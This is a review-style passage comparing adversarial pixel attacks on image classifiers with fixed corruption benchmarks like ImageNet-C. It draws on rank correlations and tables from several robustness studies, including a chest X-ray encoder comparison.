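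Noise tests also can't confirm that a model is safe from pixel searches. With the same noise and a flat decision boundary, a model that makes no errors when pixels change by an average of one level or less would fail on fewer than 1 in 10⁸⁰ noisy copies. Noise tests couldn't distinguish it from a much weaker model that fails on 1 in a billion.

The derivation also doesn't cover fog, which changes an image in very different directions from noise. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used spatial frequency to explain why training on noise or pixel attacks makes classifiers worse under fog and contrast changes. Noise is a high-frequency change because it varies from pixel to pixel, while fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency because they affect broad areas. Both kinds of training made classifiers more robust to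 high-frequency corruptions but less robust to low-frequency ones.

A model hardened against pixel searches can improve on a suite's noise corruptions and get worse on fog, so its average score may hardly change. This is evidence against using the average as a proxy for robustness to those searches. It is compatible with the view that searches and suites expose shared errors only if that view is limited to similar kinds of image changes.

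### Pixel attacks against other searches

The first version of ImageNet-UA tested whether a model that withstands one kind of search withstands others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained each of 48 networks on attacked images to make it more robust, then tested the networks with eight attacks. They used 100 ImageNet categories to save computation. Three of the attacks search over versions of ImageNet-C corruptions: fog patterns, the brightness and direction of snowflakes, and the frequency values inside a JPEG file.

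Their score for a network *M* under attack *A* resembles ImageNet-C's corruption error, but the yardstick is the best accuracy that any hardened reference network reaches, not AlexNet's error:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{best}}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The table shows scores for networks hardened against the usual pixel attack, which limits how much each pixel value can change. The six values of *ε* are attack strengths, and higher scores are better. The last column averages the scores under six other attacks.

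| Largest change in training (levels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Score, same pixel attack | Score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild hardening raises the scores under both the training attack and the other attacks. Beyond 4 levels, the score under the training attack keeps rising until 16, while the score under the other attacks falls. Some of this decline may reflect the loss of clean accuracy. Across the six hardened networks in the table, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.31.

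Training on pixel attacks with limited total Euclidean size worked better, raising the average score under the six other attacks to 50.7. Scores rose substantially under every attack except fog. This kind of training had also done little against random fog, so the type of change seems to matter more here than whether it was found by search or picked at random.

Kang and colleagues did not run ImageNet-C, but they tested two training methods that Mintun and colleagues later compared on fixed suites. The table shows the two studies side by side.

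| ResNet-50 training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Score, six searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | 13.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 23.2 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally on ImageNet-C, but AugMix gains more than three times as much as Patch Gaussian under the searches. AugMix also does better on ImageNet-C-bar, a suite of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. This weakly suggests that a broader fixed suite may be a better proxy for searches than ImageNet-C is, which would support a modified form of the proxy view. The comparison covers only three networks, and the two studies may have used different copies of them.

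AugMix roughly doubled the scores under the snow and fog searches but left the score under the JPEG search at 1.8. Its average was less than half that of the best pixel-hardened network.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later revised the benchmark. The revision keeps the title and the 2019 date but includes DINOv2, which came out in 2023. It adds eighteen new attacks and reports accuracy averaged over eight of them. Each attack uses gradients to adjust a small set of parameters, such as the colours of polygons laid over the picture. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the models.

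| Model | Clean | Pixel attack, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | JPEG attack | Polygon attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 |
| ViT base, hardened on pixel attacks | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt V2 large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(One of the paper's two tables gives 27.7 for DINOv2 under the pixel attack. That is its average over the eight attacks, so the figure probably slipped into the wrong column.)

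DINOv2 and the hardened vision transformer have similar averages but almost opposite strengths. A tester would choose the transformer after running only the JPEG attack, but DINOv2 after running only the polygon attack. The pixel attack can't separate ConvNeXt V2 from ResNet-50, though their averages differ by more than 17 points. Because the searches rank models differently, whether the suite agrees with a search depends on which search the tester uses.

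Kaufmann and colleagues also increased the number of search steps and averaged the results over all their models. Unoptimised attacks did moderate damage, much like common corruptions, but optimised ones caused large drops in accuracy. This comparison separates the effect of the search from that of the search space, which few studies do. But the average doesn't show whether optimisation changes the models' ranking. A model that ranks first under random snow might also rank first under optimised snow, in which case a random test, which takes less compute, would be enough to choose it.

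### Training for one kind of robustness

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained some networks to withstand common perturbations and others to withstand pixel attacks, then tested whether each kind of training also improved robustness to the other. Their main network, a ResNet-18, sorted ImageNet photographs into five broad groups: birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They scored it by retention.

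They did not use ImageNet-C, because it contains several noises and blurs but no rotations, shifts or hidden areas. They started from seventeen perturbations and applied two filters:

1. Remove perturbations that barely hurt an ordinary network. JPEG compression went at this step, with retention above 0.97.
2. Keep only one of any group in which training on one member also protects against the others.

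The three types of noise are an example of how the second filter worked. The ordinary network's retention was 0.81 under Gaussian noise, 0.79 under salt-and-pepper noise and 0.87 under speckle noise. After training on any one of them, retention was at least 0.96 under all three. Similarly, after training on any one of the four blurs, retention was at least 0.89 under all four. Laugros and colleagues therefore kept one noise and one blur in a final set of ten perturbations.

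The blur result contradicts the earlier finding, which Hendrycks and Dietterich cited, that a network trained on one type of blur does poorly on others. The results may differ because sorting birds from fish requires less fine detail than telling apart 1,000 categories. This may also explain why JPEG compression looked harmless, even though it lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 23 points.

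Laugros and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent. Their study tests the same networks for both, and it is the clearest support for the view that these are separate properties. But an experiment like this can't establish independence, because it only shows how a few training methods affect results on one small task. It doesn't show whether ordinary models that do well on one test also do well on the other.

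The strengths were not matched either. The attacks changed each value by a random amount between about 1 and 13 brightness levels, while the common perturbations ranged from the point where accuracy began to fall to the point where they visibly disturbed people. The second filter removed perturbations that protect against each other, so the final set is more varied than ImageNet-C, and results on it are less likely to rise and fall with results on any single attack.

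Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of transfer without using a search. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, they fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but these ordinary corruptions did not depend on the model. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, and training on noise brought similar gains on noisy images. Training on one corruption hardly changed accuracy under the other.

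Each test used 1,000 new images, so the study could have missed a transfer of one or two points. It doesn't show which of the three views is right, because it included no search to compare with the corruptions. It does show that "separate properties" exist within a fixed suite. If training affects performance on blur and noise separately, the attack being adversarial isn't needed to explain a failure to transfer between noise and a pixel attack.

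### Rankings of 36 models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, provide the largest set of rankings. They tested 36 models, including DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP 2, in six categories. These were ImageNet-C with all nineteen corruptions, random colour and brightness changes, patterns of circles, patterns of polygons, objects cut out and placed on new backgrounds, and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other renditions.

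The study calls all six perturbations "attacks" and reports attack success rates, but people designed the patterns by hand, and every model received the same ones. The study therefore compares fixed suites with one another and gives only indirect evidence of how a search would rank the models.

The correlations below are derived from their published results. The last column covers the twelve models with the lowest success rates on ImageNet-C.

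| Test | Average success rate (%) | Rank correlation with ImageNet-C, all 36 | Same, best twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon patterns | 45.2 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Circle patterns | 49.0 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Colour and brightness | 8.0 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| New backgrounds | 23.0 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Paintings and sketches | 27.1 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

Across all 36 models, robustness on ImageNet-C predicts robustness to the polygon patterns well, with a rank correlation of 0.87, even though ImageNet-C contains nothing like them. Clean accuracy explains only a little of this, since adjusting for it lowers the correlation to about 0.80. The patterns are also a crude substitute for a worst-case test, because the most damaging setting for every model was one of them. Ranking the models by that worst setting still gives a correlation of 0.82 with ImageNet-C's average.

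Much of the agreement comes from the wide range of models. ImageNet-C's average success rate runs from 9.6% for the largest DINOv2 to 56.9% for ViT-MAE, and almost any test will put those two in the same order. Among the best twelve models, which are the ones a team would be choosing between, the correlation with the patterns is 0.50 or less. With only twelve models, the plausible range for a correlation of 0.50 is about −0.1 to 0.8. But Müller and colleagues found a similar loss of agreement when they ranked the top 50 classifiers under different lens blurs.

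Models trained on images paired with text do much better on paintings and sketches than their ImageNet-C results suggest. The smaller SigLIP is near the bottom on ImageNet-C but sixth on ImageNet-R, probably because its web-scale training images include many drawings. Only two of the best twelve models on ImageNet-C were trained on images paired with text, so this difference mostly disappears in the last column.

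Changing only the strength of a perturbation can reverse the ranking of two models. The study includes two CLIP models with the same design, one trained on images from DFN-2B and the other on images from MetaCLIP's full collection. The DFN model does better at all five severities of ImageNet-C.

| Opacity of the circles (out of 255) | DFN model, success rate (%) | MetaCLIP model, success rate (%) |
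|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| 80 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| 110 | 63.2 | 55.6 |
| 140 | 87.7 | 77.3 |

The table shows that changing the strength of the circles is enough to reverse the ranking: the DFN model does better with faint circles and the MetaCLIP model does better with heavy ones. If a tester compared ImageNet-C only with the heaviest circles, the reversal would look like a disagreement between two kinds of test. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing a search with a suite, because a search usually pushes its perturbation to the limit of its budget.

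Zimmerli and colleagues tested people on one of the harshest polygon patterns. Six participants sorted 25 images at each of four opacities into ten easily distinguished categories, with no time limit. At the highest opacity they were right 93.3% of the time. On the same ten categories, the base-size DINOv2 scored 86.5%, a CLIP model 69.1% and an ordinary ResNet-50 26.2%. People can therefore still recognise the objects under this pattern, at least when they have only ten categories to choose from. The test did not include the heaviest circles, which did the most damage to many of the models.

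They also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on polygon patterns, and one reached 87.2% on the same human-tested pattern, slightly above DINOv2. The training also helped with patterns that had other shapes and spacings, but much less with new colours. This is another case where training protects against one family of changes and little beyond it.

Zimmerli and colleagues' rankings support the proxy view for a rough first selection of models. They don't test it for searches, because a search could choose a different pattern for each model. Zimmerli and colleagues found that models in the same family tended to share a worst pattern, but that the worst pattern sometimes differed between families. A search would exploit those differences, and could change the order of models that rank close together on a common set of patterns.

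### Attacks and corruptions on chest X-ray encoders

The chest X-ray study by Mansur and colleagues ran both searches and corruptions on the same four frozen encoders. I-JEPA was trained on ordinary photographs, and the other three on medical images. The table gives each encoder's AUROC at the strongest setting of each test. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
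|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SPSA attack | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Contrast | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The attacks and the noise test agree closely. They hurt I-JEPA most and leave the medical encoders almost unchanged. Brightness and contrast changes give the opposite result, with I-JEPA scoring highest of the four encoders under both. Averaging the three corruptions would hide this contrast, because I-JEPA's average of about 0.60 is almost the same as X-WIN's 0.59.

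These results seem to match the shared-errors view, which predicts that noise and pixel searches find the same weakness and that changes of another kind find a different one. But the attacks may agree with noise because they barely searched. The Boundary Attack starts from a large random change that alters the model's answer, then gradually shrinks it while keeping the answer wrong. Mansur and colleagues allowed it 80 queries per image, where such attacks normally need thousands. Most of the original random change probably remains after so few steps, so the attack may effectively be a second noise test.

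The SPSA attack also looks weak. It estimates a harmful direction from how the embedding responds to small random changes, without using gradients. Even with a budget of 0.20, a fifth of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it left three encoders' scores unchanged. Gradient searches have defeated ordinary encoders with a sixth of that budget. A stronger search might well defeat all four encoders and remove the differences between them.

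The encoders' clean scores are low, so they had little room to fall, and the test used only 1,000 images. Mansur and colleagues attribute a difference of 0.01 to chance. I-JEPA's losses of 0.11 under noise and 0.12 under the Boundary Attack are more likely to be real, as is the medical encoders' weakness to brightness. The tests were not matched in strength, and more than doubling an X-ray's brightness can turn large areas pure white, which removes information no encoder could recover.

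The study comes closest to the needed comparison because it tests the same encoders with both searches and corruptions. Its results tentatively support the shared-errors view for noise-like changes. They also give a reason to doubt any suite average as a proxy, because a hospital with noisy scanners would need a different encoder from one with badly calibrated brightness.
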